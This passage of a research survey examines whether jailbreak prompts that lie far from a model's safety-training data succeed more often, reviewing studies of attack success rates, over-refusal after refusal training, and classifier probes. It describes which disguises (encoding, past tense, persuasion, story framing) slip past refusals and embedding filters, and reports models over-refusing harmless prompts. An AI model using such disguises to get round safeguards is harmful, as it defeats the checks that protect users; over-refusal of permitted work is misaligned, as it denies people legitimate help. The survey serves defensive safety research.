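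A developer who wants to fill a gap would therefore do better to judge new prompts by what they add to the existing data than by how well each attack works alone. Embedding distance might be a way to estimate this with little compute, since attacks that lie close together may well be redundant. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the distances between their attacks, so they could not check whether the attacks that work well together are also far apart.

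## Do attacks farther from the safety data succeed more often?

If models fail more often on prompts far from their safety corpus, a developer could use distance to find likely failures before an attacker does. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most who measured distance measured it to something other than a safety corpus, such as a single harmful question. Others knew the exact corpus but did not measure the attacks' distance from it.

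### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers first tested this idea on images. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues studied adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on images with small changes designed to fool it. They measured each test image's distance to the five closest training images, then attacked the test image. Attacks succeeded more often on images that were farther from the training data. This held on all three datasets, whether the distances were calculated with embeddings from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one.

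Attacks worked on 37.9% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 that the classifier had labelled correctly. The rate was 9.7% for handwritten digits in MNIST and 6.4% for pictures of clothes in Fashion-MNIST. CIFAR-10's test images were also the farthest from their training set. Of the other two, MNIST was farther by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Fashion-MNIST was slightly farther by nearest-neighbour distance.

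Zhang and colleagues call a region with few training images a "blind spot" and estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images lie in one. They may have based this estimate on attack success instead of distance. The classifier mislabelled 13% of the images without any attack, and including those that were successfully attacked brings the total to 46%. If the estimate comes from that total, it can't also be evidence that distance causes the failures.

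They also found that small changes in contrast could make images much easier to attack. Reducing the contrast of the MNIST digits by 30% left the classifier's accuracy at about 98%, but the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 82%, even with a stricter definition of success. The distances to the training images hardly changed, so although distance tracked attack success among ordinary test images, it did not reflect this much larger increase.

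The comparison with jailbreaks is also inexact. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each image was from the training data before attacking it, while studies of jailbreaks usually measure the finished attack prompt. A closer equivalent would be to test whether harmful requests on unusual topics are easier to disguise.

### Questions related to a harmful seed

Addepalli and colleagues tested about 1,000 natural questions related to each of 100 harmful seed questions in JailbreakBench. They used the encoder Gecko to measure how similar each question was to its seed. On GPT-3.5, the attack success rate fell as similarity rose, but was still close to 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

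The fall in ASR may be partly a result of how successes were counted. A seed appears to count as a success if at least one question above the similarity threshold draws a harmful answer, so raising the threshold leaves each seed with fewer chances to succeed. Suppose every question has a 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer, whatever its similarity. A seed with 50 questions above the threshold then has a 78% chance of at least one success, while a seed with 10 has a 26% chance. ASR would fall as the threshold rose, even though similarity made no difference.

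The same way of counting makes GPT-4o look more vulnerable than a per-prompt success rate would. For 89% of the seeds, at least one of the 1,000 questions drew a harmful answer. For 68%, at least ten did, and for 8%, at least 100 did. An average of 36 of the 1,000 questions worked, so an attacker who can try them all will usually succeed even though a single question chosen at random will usually fail. Some of the failures may have been harmless questions, which the judge was told to mark as safe.

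The averages allow a better test of distance because they count every question. Addepalli and colleagues also tested 1,000 simple paraphrases of each seed. These were generally closer to the seed than the related questions. The first column of numbers below shows the share of seeds that drew a harmful answer at least once in 100 direct attempts.

| Model | Seeds answered | Successes per 1,000 related questions | Successes per 1,000 paraphrases |
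|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 36 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3% | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 123 | 264 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50% | 71 | 182 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 95 | 357 |

On the three models that nearly always refused the seeds, the related questions worked more often than the paraphrases, though the difference for Gemma could be chance. On the other three, the paraphrases worked two to four times as often as the related questions. The distance hypothesis predicts this pattern if only the first three models had seen the seeds in safety training, because a prompt's closeness to a question should protect a model only if the model has learned to refuse that question.

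However, a model that recognises obvious harm could produce the same pattern even if it wasn't trained on the seeds. A paraphrase keeps the whole harmful request, so a cautious model should refuse it more readily than a vaguer question, while a less cautious model should give it a more harmful answer than it gives the vaguer question. It is also only a guess that the seeds were in any model's safety data.

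The table also casts doubt on the similarity plot, which used GPT-3.5, because the closer set of questions succeeded more than twice as often per prompt on that model. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the similarity measurement on a current model.

### Paraphrases that lower the quality of answers

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tested Llama 2 13B on 100 ordinary user queries, each with ten paraphrases that kept its meaning. A reward model scored the responses on 19 qualities, including helpfulness and safety. For each query, Fu and Barez measured the Euclidean distance in Llama's activations between the original wording and the paraphrase whose response scored lowest.

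The score tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was farther away. The rank correlation was 0.36, so distance accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks. With only 100 queries, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.5.

Fu and Barez also found that the worst paraphrase was farther from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. This is less convincing because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases but not the original queries. If the paraphrases share a style, even the best one might be farther from the original than from the other paraphrases. A better test would compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the other nine paraphrases' distances from it.

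The study supports the general idea that models become less reliable as wording moves away from a familiar version. But it didn't measure refusal, and it measured distance from the original query rather than from any training data.

### Refusal near a known safety corpus

Research on over-refusal tests more directly how far refusal spreads from a safety corpus. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a known set of harmful requests paired with refusals. They then used GPT-4o to remove the harmful parts of each request and rewrite the harmless remainder in three steps, each less similar to the training request. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally, and eventually one about safely obtaining documents from an office.

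The table shows the percentage of these prompts that two models refused before and after training. In training, harmful examples had a weight of 0.2 and ordinary harmless instructions had a weight of 0.8. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything before training.

| Harmless prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
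| Harmful parts removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Some details removed | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Much more general | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Training made the models refuse harmless prompts more often, especially prompts that resembled the training data. Llama 2 already refused the closest prompts more often than the most general ones before training, which accounts for part of the gap afterward. Training raised its refusal rate by 45 percentage points for the closest prompts and 29 for the most general ones. For Llama 3, the increases were 68 and 43 points.

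Xue and colleagues also tested harmless questions from a separate benchmark. They used the model's activations to compute each question's average cosine similarity to the 5 to 20 most similar harmless rewrites of the training requests. The questions the model refused were closer to the rewrites than the questions it answered were. This is nearly the nearest-neighbour measurement needed to test the distance hypothesis, but for harmless questions instead of attacks.

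There is a theoretical reason to expect attacks farther from the safety data to succeed more often. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to give a response to one prompt also makes that response more likely for a related prompt. The increase is roughly proportional to a kernel, a measure of similarity between the two prompts that changes during training. This kernel differs from cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, so two prompts whose embeddings are far apart may still affect each other strongly during training.

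How far refusal spreads also depends on what else is in the training data. When Xue and colleagues trained the Llama 3 model only on harmful examples, it refused 96% of even the most general prompts. In another experiment, they added about 22,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the model still refused 96% of school mathematics problems. When they instead added 248 harmless examples made from the harmful requests, it refused 1% of them. The mathematics problems are presumably very far from the harmful requests in both cases, so that distance alone could not have predicted the difference.

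### Missing data or unused knowledge?

*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* comes closer to testing the hypothesis on attacks. It trains Llama 3.1 base models, which had no earlier safety training, on harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary instructions, so the exact set of safety prompts the models saw is known. It then tests the models on plain harmful requests and several kinds of jailbreak.

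Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to refuse immediately. The authors compared it with their own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, which teaches the model to reason about a request before refusing it. The table gives the ASR in percent for different numbers of harmful training requests. A safety classifier judged one response to each prompt.

| Attack | 8B, 800 refusals | 8B, 5,000 refusals | 8B, 5,000 with reasoning | 70B, 800 refusals | 70B, 5,000 refusals | 70B, 5,000 with reasoning |
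|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 11 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 31.5 | 45.5 | 4 | 55 | 70 | 4 |
| Encoded requests | 50 | 58 | 0 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past-tense requests | 66 | 50 | 17 | 69 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasive requests | 84 | 92 | 44 | 86 | 72 | 38 |

The refusal-trained models handled plain requests well and did much worse on every kind of jailbreak, which fits the hypothesis. The jailbreaks' relative success rates fit it less well. Putting a request in the past tense changes little of its wording, so most sentence encoders would probably place it near the training data. Yet on the 8B model, past-tense requests worked slightly more often than the much more elaborate jailbreaks shared online, while on the 70B model they were the least successful jailbreak, as the hypothesis predicts.

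Adding more plain requests did not always help either. The ASR of the online jailbreaks rose on both models, even though more data should generally bring the nearest training prompt closer to an attack. One possible reason is that the larger dataset had a smaller share of refusals, since harmful requests made up 14% of it and 24% of the smaller one.

The reasoning models provide the strongest evidence against relying on prompt distance alone. Their training used the same harmful requests, so a fixed encoder would measure nearly the same distances to the attacks. But on the 8B model, the ASR fell from 58% to 0% for encoded requests and from 92% to 44% for persuasive requests. The responses in the safety data, and the extra computation they teach the model to do, can matter more than how far the prompts are from the attacks.

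The claim that refusal-trained models have safety knowledge they fail to use is based partly on sampling many responses to each prompt and counting only the safest. On the 8B model, taking 64 samples reduced the ASR of persuasive requests from 92% to 32%. This test is very lenient because an attack succeeds only if all 64 responses are harmful. A prompt that drew harmful responses 95% of the time would count as a successful attack only about 4% of the time. The improvement from reasoning is better evidence for the claim.

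To explain the failures, the authors also cite a standard result about models tested on unfamiliar data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, $d$ is a distance between the training and test prompts in the model's own representation, and $\lambda$ is an error that cannot be removed. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a large distance does not imply many errors. A small distance guarantees few errors if the other terms are also small. The authors illustrate the distance with two-dimensional plots of activations but do not calculate it, so their study cannot show whether it predicts ASR.

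A more recent defence suggests that leaving jailbreaks out of the training prompts can matter very little. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, which are parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training prompts also included human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings. This is probably because the model could already recognise the disguised requests as harmful and the defence made it act on this more reliably.

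### How much could distance predict?

Even a perfect measure of distance to the safety corpus would miss differences between models trained on the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed. They then made two versions of each model by safety-training it on the same examples in two different orders.

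Chang and colleagues gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 responses to each, and recorded how often the model did not refuse. Two models from the same pre-training run had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pre-training runs on the same data. Changing the pre-training data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779.

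This sets a limit on what distance can predict. If the encoder and safety corpus are fixed, a prompt has the same distance in every run. When many runs have an average correlation of $r$ with each other, a fixed set of prompt scores can have an average correlation of at most $\sqrt{r}$ with those runs. With $r = 0.811$, the limit is about 0.90, which would account for 81% of the variation between prompts. This limit is high enough for distance to be useful, but the study does not show how close any actual distance measure comes to it.

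This result is a bigger problem for studies that rank a few kinds of attack on a single model. When two models were trained on the same data in separate runs, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates was the most successful on both only 27% of the time. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other about a quarter of the time. If a study compares the distances of five attacks with their ASRs on one model, a different training run could easily change the result.

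Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety data with examples from other public datasets and found that pre-training runs still differed by about the same amount. A more direct test of distance would be to train the same base model on each safety corpus in turn and see whether it becomes weaker on the prompts farther from the new corpus.

The 0.90 limit does not apply to measurements made inside each model, because activations can differ between runs. For example, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that attack success rate correlates strongly with one direction in the activations of two Llama 2 models.

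### Predicting which models will fail

Another approach predicts attack success from how similarly models behave. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers. They gave the models the same prompts and turned the responses into embeddings. For two models $i$ and $j$ and a set of $m$ prompts, the distance is

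$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_F$$

where $\mu_i$ is a table with the average embedding of model $i$'s responses to each prompt, and the double bars with the subscript $F$ denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To predict a new model's ASR, Helm and colleagues find the models closest to it and average their known ASRs.

With 50 prompts, the distance method alone scored 0.87 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and random guesses score about 0.25. Combining it with the attack success rate measured on those same 50 prompts raised the score to 0.94. A full evaluation would have used 2,622 prompts.

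With 50 prompts, the direct measurement had an average weight of 84% in the final prediction, and adding the distances between models reduced the average error in predicted attack success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. With five prompts, adding them reduced the error by about 5 points, so the distances are most useful when a tester can send very few prompts.

Helm and colleagues' method predicts a new model's average ASR across prompts, while distance to the safety corpus is supposed to predict which prompts have high ASRs on a given model. Their method has the advantage of working on closed models, because it needs only responses, but it can't identify which prompts a developer should add to the safety data.

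A second experiment tested one model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. The model's safety corpus and the attacks stayed the same, so the distance between them could not explain any of this variation. Someone testing whether distance predicts attack success would need to keep the system prompt fixed.

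### Data for a direct test

No published study seems to have measured how far several families of attack lie from a known safety corpus and compared those distances with ASR. The closest numerical result for language models is that they refuse harmless prompts less often when those prompts lie farther from the training data. For attacks, Addepalli and colleagues' comparison of paraphrases and related questions is consistent with the hypothesis, but it covers only one kind of natural question, and nobody outside the companies can see the safety corpus. The low success rate of IMAGINE's synthetic prompts also suggests that distance can help only those attacks that could otherwise work.

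Much of the data for a proper test is already public. Chang and colleagues released their models' weights and the judge's label for each prompt, and they identified each prompt by its source in a public benchmark. The supervised safety data come from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that models should decline. A researcher could measure the distance from each attack to the nearest safety prompt and compare it with how often the models failed to refuse, without generating any new responses.

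The prompts would also allow a fairly well-controlled comparison, because 1,212 of them combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. Comparing templates on the same request would hold the underlying harm fixed, and comparing requests within the same template would show whether distance still matters. Repeating this across the 75 pre-training runs would show whether any correlation depends on a particular model.

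The judge's errors could still bias the comparison if they were more common for distant attacks. The judge rated 53% of responses to the jailbreaks as non-refusals, but Chang and colleagues' audit put the true figure at about 28%. The team also removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety training data, so the comparison would have few attacks at the shortest distances, where the hypothesis predicts the most reliable refusal.

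## Does the distance reflect harmfulness, or only wording, length and source?

Even if a study found that distant attacks succeed more often, it would be unclear what the distance measured. A prompt may lie far from a safety corpus because it asks for a kind of harm the corpus lacks, or because it is long, is in another language or comes from a dataset with unusual formatting.

How much this matters depends on what the distance is used for. If models learn to refuse particular wordings, a distance that mostly reflects wording could still predict which attacks will succeed. But a developer who assumes every coverage gap is a missing kind of harm could write thousands of prompts about harms the corpus already covers.

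### Three assumptions

Using distance as a guide to harm requires assuming that prompts close together are about equally harmful, that prompts far apart ask for different things, and that the encoder's output does not depend on features unrelated to harm, such as length, formatting and the dataset writers' habits. All three assumptions have clear exceptions.

### Close prompts that differ in harm

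Harmless questions that look harmful provide a direct test. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions of ten types for *XSTest* to measure over-refusal. They then changed as few words as possible to create 200 clearly unsafe counterparts. For example, they turned a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, wrote the 50 missing counterparts and measured the similarity of each pair with 11 sentence encoders. Two random prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 with one encoder and 0.72 with another, so the team rescaled the scores:

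$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - m}{1 - m}$$

Here $m$ is the encoder's average similarity for random pairs. A score of 0 means two prompts are no more alike than a typical random pair, and 1 means their embeddings point the same way. The table shows the average over all the encoders and how often Llama 2 refused the safe questions in 2023 with its original system prompt.

| Type of safe question | Similarity to unsafe counterpart | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
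|---|---|---|---|
| Historical events | 0.64 | 32% | 4% |
| Safe context, such as a video game | 0.59 | 96% | 4% |
| Discrimination against a nonsensical group | 0.53 | 60% | 16% |
| Definitions | 0.52 | 40% | 16% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 0.50 | 44% | 36% |
| Safe target, such as weeds | 0.49 | 40% | 24% |
| Words with two meanings | 0.42 | 28% | 24% |
| Details of public figures and places | 0.39 | 12% | 0% |
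| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 0.37 | 16% | 24% |
| Figures of speech | 0.36 | 12% | 68% |

Every type scores well above 0, so a safe question usually lies much closer to its unsafe counterpart than to a random prompt. The encoders separated safe from unsafe questions fairly well when they involved figures of speech or double meanings. They did worse when the difference depended on a few words of context, such as stealing a car in a video game versus in real life. Most of them also barely separated a question about why Hitler attacked Poland from one about why he was right to attack it.

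The types with the closest pairs were mostly the ones that Llama 2 fully refused most often. The rank correlation across the ten types is about 0.77, which would fit the idea that refusal spreads to nearby prompts. But the correlation falls to about 0.16 if partial refusals count too, so the evidence for that idea is weak.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 make five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words. The version closest to the original had an average rescaled similarity of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the encoder. A harmful prompt and a harmless one can therefore be close together, at least for short English prompts. The study did not include jailbreaks.

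The embeddings contain some information about kinds of harm. Kim and colleagues looked at each unsafe prompt's ten nearest neighbours and found that requests for personal data were the most likely to have neighbours from their own category, and requests for disinformation the least. However, all the prompts in this test were unsafe, so it shows only that encoders can distinguish some topics, which is easier than distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

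### Close compared with what?

A small distance to a safety corpus is also limited as evidence of harm, because the prompt may resemble harmless prompts on the same topic even more than it resembles the corpus's harmful requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, demonstrates a similar problem with models' responses. A simple way to score a response's safety is to take its cosine similarity to the average embedding of known safe responses. If $\mu_s$ is the average safe embedding and $\mu_u$ the average unsafe one, then safe responses outscore unsafe ones by an average of

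$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2 - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{\lVert\mu_s\rVert}$$

This can be negative. For example, if $\mu_s$ is (0.6, 0.2) and $\mu_u$ is (0.8, −0.1), the numerator is 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06. The unsafe responses are then more similar to the safe average than the safe responses are.

Kadadekar tested the score on two datasets with human labels, comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. Results were measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score's AUC was between 0.46 and 0.55 across four encoders. Response length alone gave 0.53 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. Scoring responses along the difference between the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses raised the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.74.

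Kadadekar tested similarity to a single average, so nearest-neighbour distance might do better. Still, the result is another reason to measure distance to harmless prompts as well as to the safety corpus.

### Distant prompts that ask for the same thing

Disguising a request can move it far in embedding space without changing its meaning. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a filter that embeds each prompt with BGE-small, a compact English encoder, then uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter caught only 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts, but it caught all 100 once a preprocessing step had decoded them. The encoder couldn't capture the meaning of the encoded text, but a language model that can decode it might still answer the request.

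Translation is harder to assess. The filter caught 95.9% of the 2,568 harmful prompts in its test set, 800 of which were in Bengali, so it must have caught at least 87% of the Bengali ones, even though its encoder is English. But the harmless prompts all came from AlpacaEval, an English instruction dataset, so the classifier may have recognised only that Bengali text looked unlike its harmless examples. Testing the filter on harmless Bengali prompts would have settled this.

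Long framing dilutes the request even when the encoder doesn't cut the prompt off. Many sentence encoders average the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, so if a story surrounds a 15-token request in a 300-token prompt, the request supplies only 5% of the vectors averaged. The request also affects the vectors of other tokens, so its influence may be larger, but the story will probably still dominate the embedding. The prompt could then lie far from the same request without the story.

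### Length

The safety benchmarks that Bennion and colleagues compared have median prompt lengths from 55 to more than 700 characters. If a safety corpus has short prompts and the attacks are long, part of the distance between them may reflect only the difference in length.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured how text length affects cosine similarity. They cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to the same number of words and calculated the average similarity between comments at each length. With the encoder BGE-base, the average rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. With DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. With MPNet, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15, with no clear trend.

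On answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, however, similarity under MPNet fell with length up to about 40 words, while under BGE it hardly changed. A researcher therefore can't assume that MPNet is the safe choice, or that any encoder's behaviour on one kind of text will hold for jailbreaks. Liu and Shu also compared texts of equal length, whereas a study of attacks may need to compare long prompts with short ones.

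Length can affect embedding similarity even when the extra text adds no meaning. In an example from *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), two questions about different subjects had a cosine similarity of 0.06. Repeating each question many times raised it to 0.42.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that many effects blamed on length may come from averaging tokens and from changes of topic within a text. If so, matching prompts by length would not be enough, and a jailbreak that moves from a story to a technical question would also need to be compared with harmless prompts that make a similar move.

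### Recognising the dataset

Formatting and source can matter at least as much as length. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in outside text such as emails. Fomin trained probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

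In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher splits the prompts into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, so prompts from the same dataset appear in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the researcher trains the probe on all but one dataset and tests it on the remaining one. The table shows the AUC for each method.

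| Model whose activations the probe used | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

One reason for the drop is that a probe can often get the right answer by recognising the dataset. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. This doesn't explain the whole drop, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets with a reasonable mixture of both. The AUC may also exaggerate the drop somewhat, since it pools scores from different probes whose scores may be scaled differently.

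Accuracy varied widely even between similar datasets. With Llama, when Fomin left each dataset out of the training data, the probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Leaving out both lowered accuracy on the two together from 71% to 45%. This suggests that having similar prompts in the training data helps a probe, which is some support for using distance.

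Fomin then trained a classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with a baseline of 5.6%. Sentence embeddings of prompts from the same dataset were also more similar on average (0.635) than those of prompts from different datasets (0.545).

Two corpora can be far apart because of formatting alone. In Fomin's collection, one dataset presents every prompt as an email with a subject and a body, and another puts the same system prompt in front of about 10,000 prompts. Even if both datasets contained the same requests, their embeddings would probably form separate groups. But the 96.6% doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from formatting, because the datasets also differ in their topics and attacks.

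### Shortcut features

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, $w_j$, with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ was left out:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 4 to 1 when one dataset is missing, its score is 0.25. Fomin called features scoring below 0.5 shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

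"Shortcut" may be too strong a word for some of these features, because a feature that detects a real attack found in only one dataset would also lose its weight when that dataset was left out. Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

It is also hard to remove the influence of the source without losing information about harm. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predicted the dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

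In one of Fomin's comparisons, a method that classified each prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the average malicious and average harmless prompt was right 76.0% of the time on left-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for the probe. On a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the distance method was right 32% of the time and the probe 63%. So the activations contained information about harm that distance to the averages did not capture.

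### What had the probes learned?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tried to find out what such probes respond to. Their probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The drop was much larger on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench (56 to 99 points) than on the harmless instructions in Dolly (4 to 21 points).

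The probes thus classified most of the harmful prompts as harmless. A likely reason is that their harmful training examples were mainly questions, while their harmless ones, from Alpaca, were mainly instructions. AdvBench and HarmBench also consist mostly of instructions, so the probes may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions.

In the simplest of several controlled tests, Wang and colleagues replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier that counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the training datasets was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. This shows that a classifier could do well on these datasets using wording alone, but it doesn't show that the probes did so.

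A more revealing test kept the structure of harmful prompts but replaced the dangerous words with harmless ones, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these altered prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded them to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which suggests they responded to alarming words as well as sentence structure.

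Some of the word swaps produced odd sentences, and GPT-4o's rewording may have introduced a style of its own. Even so, the two tests together make it unlikely that the probes had mainly learned to recognise harm. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the harmless versions lay among the harmful originals. A nearest-neighbour distance in the same activations might therefore also fail to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones.

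The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether ordinary prompts from four datasets were safe, the models classified at least 96% of them correctly. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers did not ask about the altered prompts, but a model can evidently detect harm that a probe on its activations misses.

### Can embeddings keep the harmful meaning?

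Ahmed and colleagues are more optimistic about sentence embeddings. Their filter caught all 60 harmful prompts they tested with the kind of meaningless token noise that optimised attacks add, giving them an average harm probability of 0.79. They conclude that the embedding preserves the harmful request because the noise adds little meaning.

The filter did much worse on 60 prompts that hid a request inside a harmless-looking structure, such as a research scenario. Their average harm probability was 0.05, and the filter caught none of them at its normal threshold of 0.25. It caught all 60 at a threshold of 0.03. The paper also reports that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.03, so the lower threshold would cause no false alarms on those prompts.

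That last claim conflicts with the paper's other results. At the normal threshold, 95.2% of the prompts the filter flagged were harmful, which implies about 124 false alarms among the harmless test prompts. These appear to be the same 2,000 prompts, and if so, many of them must have scored above 0.25. The team also chose the lower threshold using the same 60 attacks that the filter then caught, so that threshold might not work as well on new attacks.

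The filter could also have done well partly by recognising prompts from AlpacaEval, which supplied all the harmless prompts in both training and testing. The harmful prompts came from other datasets, and the test used different ones from the training.

Even if the noise result holds up, it is better evidence for using classifiers than for using distances. A classifier can learn to ignore the directions in which noise moves an embedding, while a nearest-neighbour distance normally counts movement in every direction. A noisy prompt can therefore be easy to classify as harmful and still lie far from every prompt in the safety corpus.

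### Separating harm from style

The most useful control is a set of harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks. WildJailbreak includes such a set among its four groups of prompts, so a researcher could measure how far each group lies from a different safety corpus, such as Anthropic-HH. Suppose the average distance is 0.55 for the disguised harmful prompts, 0.53 for the disguised harmless ones and 0.25 for the plain harmful ones. Most of the extra distance between the disguised and plain harmful prompts would then come from the disguise, and a gap on the map would mainly show that the safety corpus lacks prompts in that format.

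The harmless prompts should also match the attacks' topics. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) matches each of nine categories of harm with handwritten harmless prompts on the same subject, such as network administration for hacking. The paper has a different purpose, but the same design would work here. Ordinary chat is too easy to tell apart from attacks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that a measure of a model's internal uncertainty separated harmful and harmless prompts less well when the harmless ones came from JailbreakBench, where many touch on sensitive subjects.

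To control for length, a researcher can compare attacks only with safety prompts of similar length. If the corpus has no prompts that long, the researcher can adapt Liu and Shu's placebo test. An earlier study had found that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis, which reproduced 81% of that difference. To adapt the test, the researcher would replace each attack with a random harmless text of the same length. If these texts lie almost as far from the safety corpus as the attacks do, length could explain most of the distance.

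Matching the prompts is safer than correcting the embeddings afterward. A common correction is to subtract the average embedding and rescale each vector to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on data from an experiment in which stories written with an AI's idea were more alike than stories written without one. The correction reversed that result with all three encoders.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can be adapted to distances. The researcher would measure how far each of several safety corpora lies from the others combined, using samples of the same size. These distances show how much difference to expect from a change of source. If an attack distribution is no farther away than a typical safety corpus, its distance is not evidence of a gap. Removing duplicates first would help, since Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the combined collection were exact copies shared between harmless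 datasets. The attacks should also come from more than one source, because otherwise the researcher cannot separate the effect of the attack method from that of the dataset's formatting.

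## Is the model's own internal representation a better place to measure?

A sentence encoder such as MPNet does not affect whether a language model refuses a prompt. An alternative is to measure distances in the activations of the target model, the one under attack. IMAGINE took its embeddings from the tenth layer of a single Qwen model, which was not always the target.

### Reasons for and against

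The main argument for using activations is that the model computes its reply from them. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, write the last step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W e_n)$$

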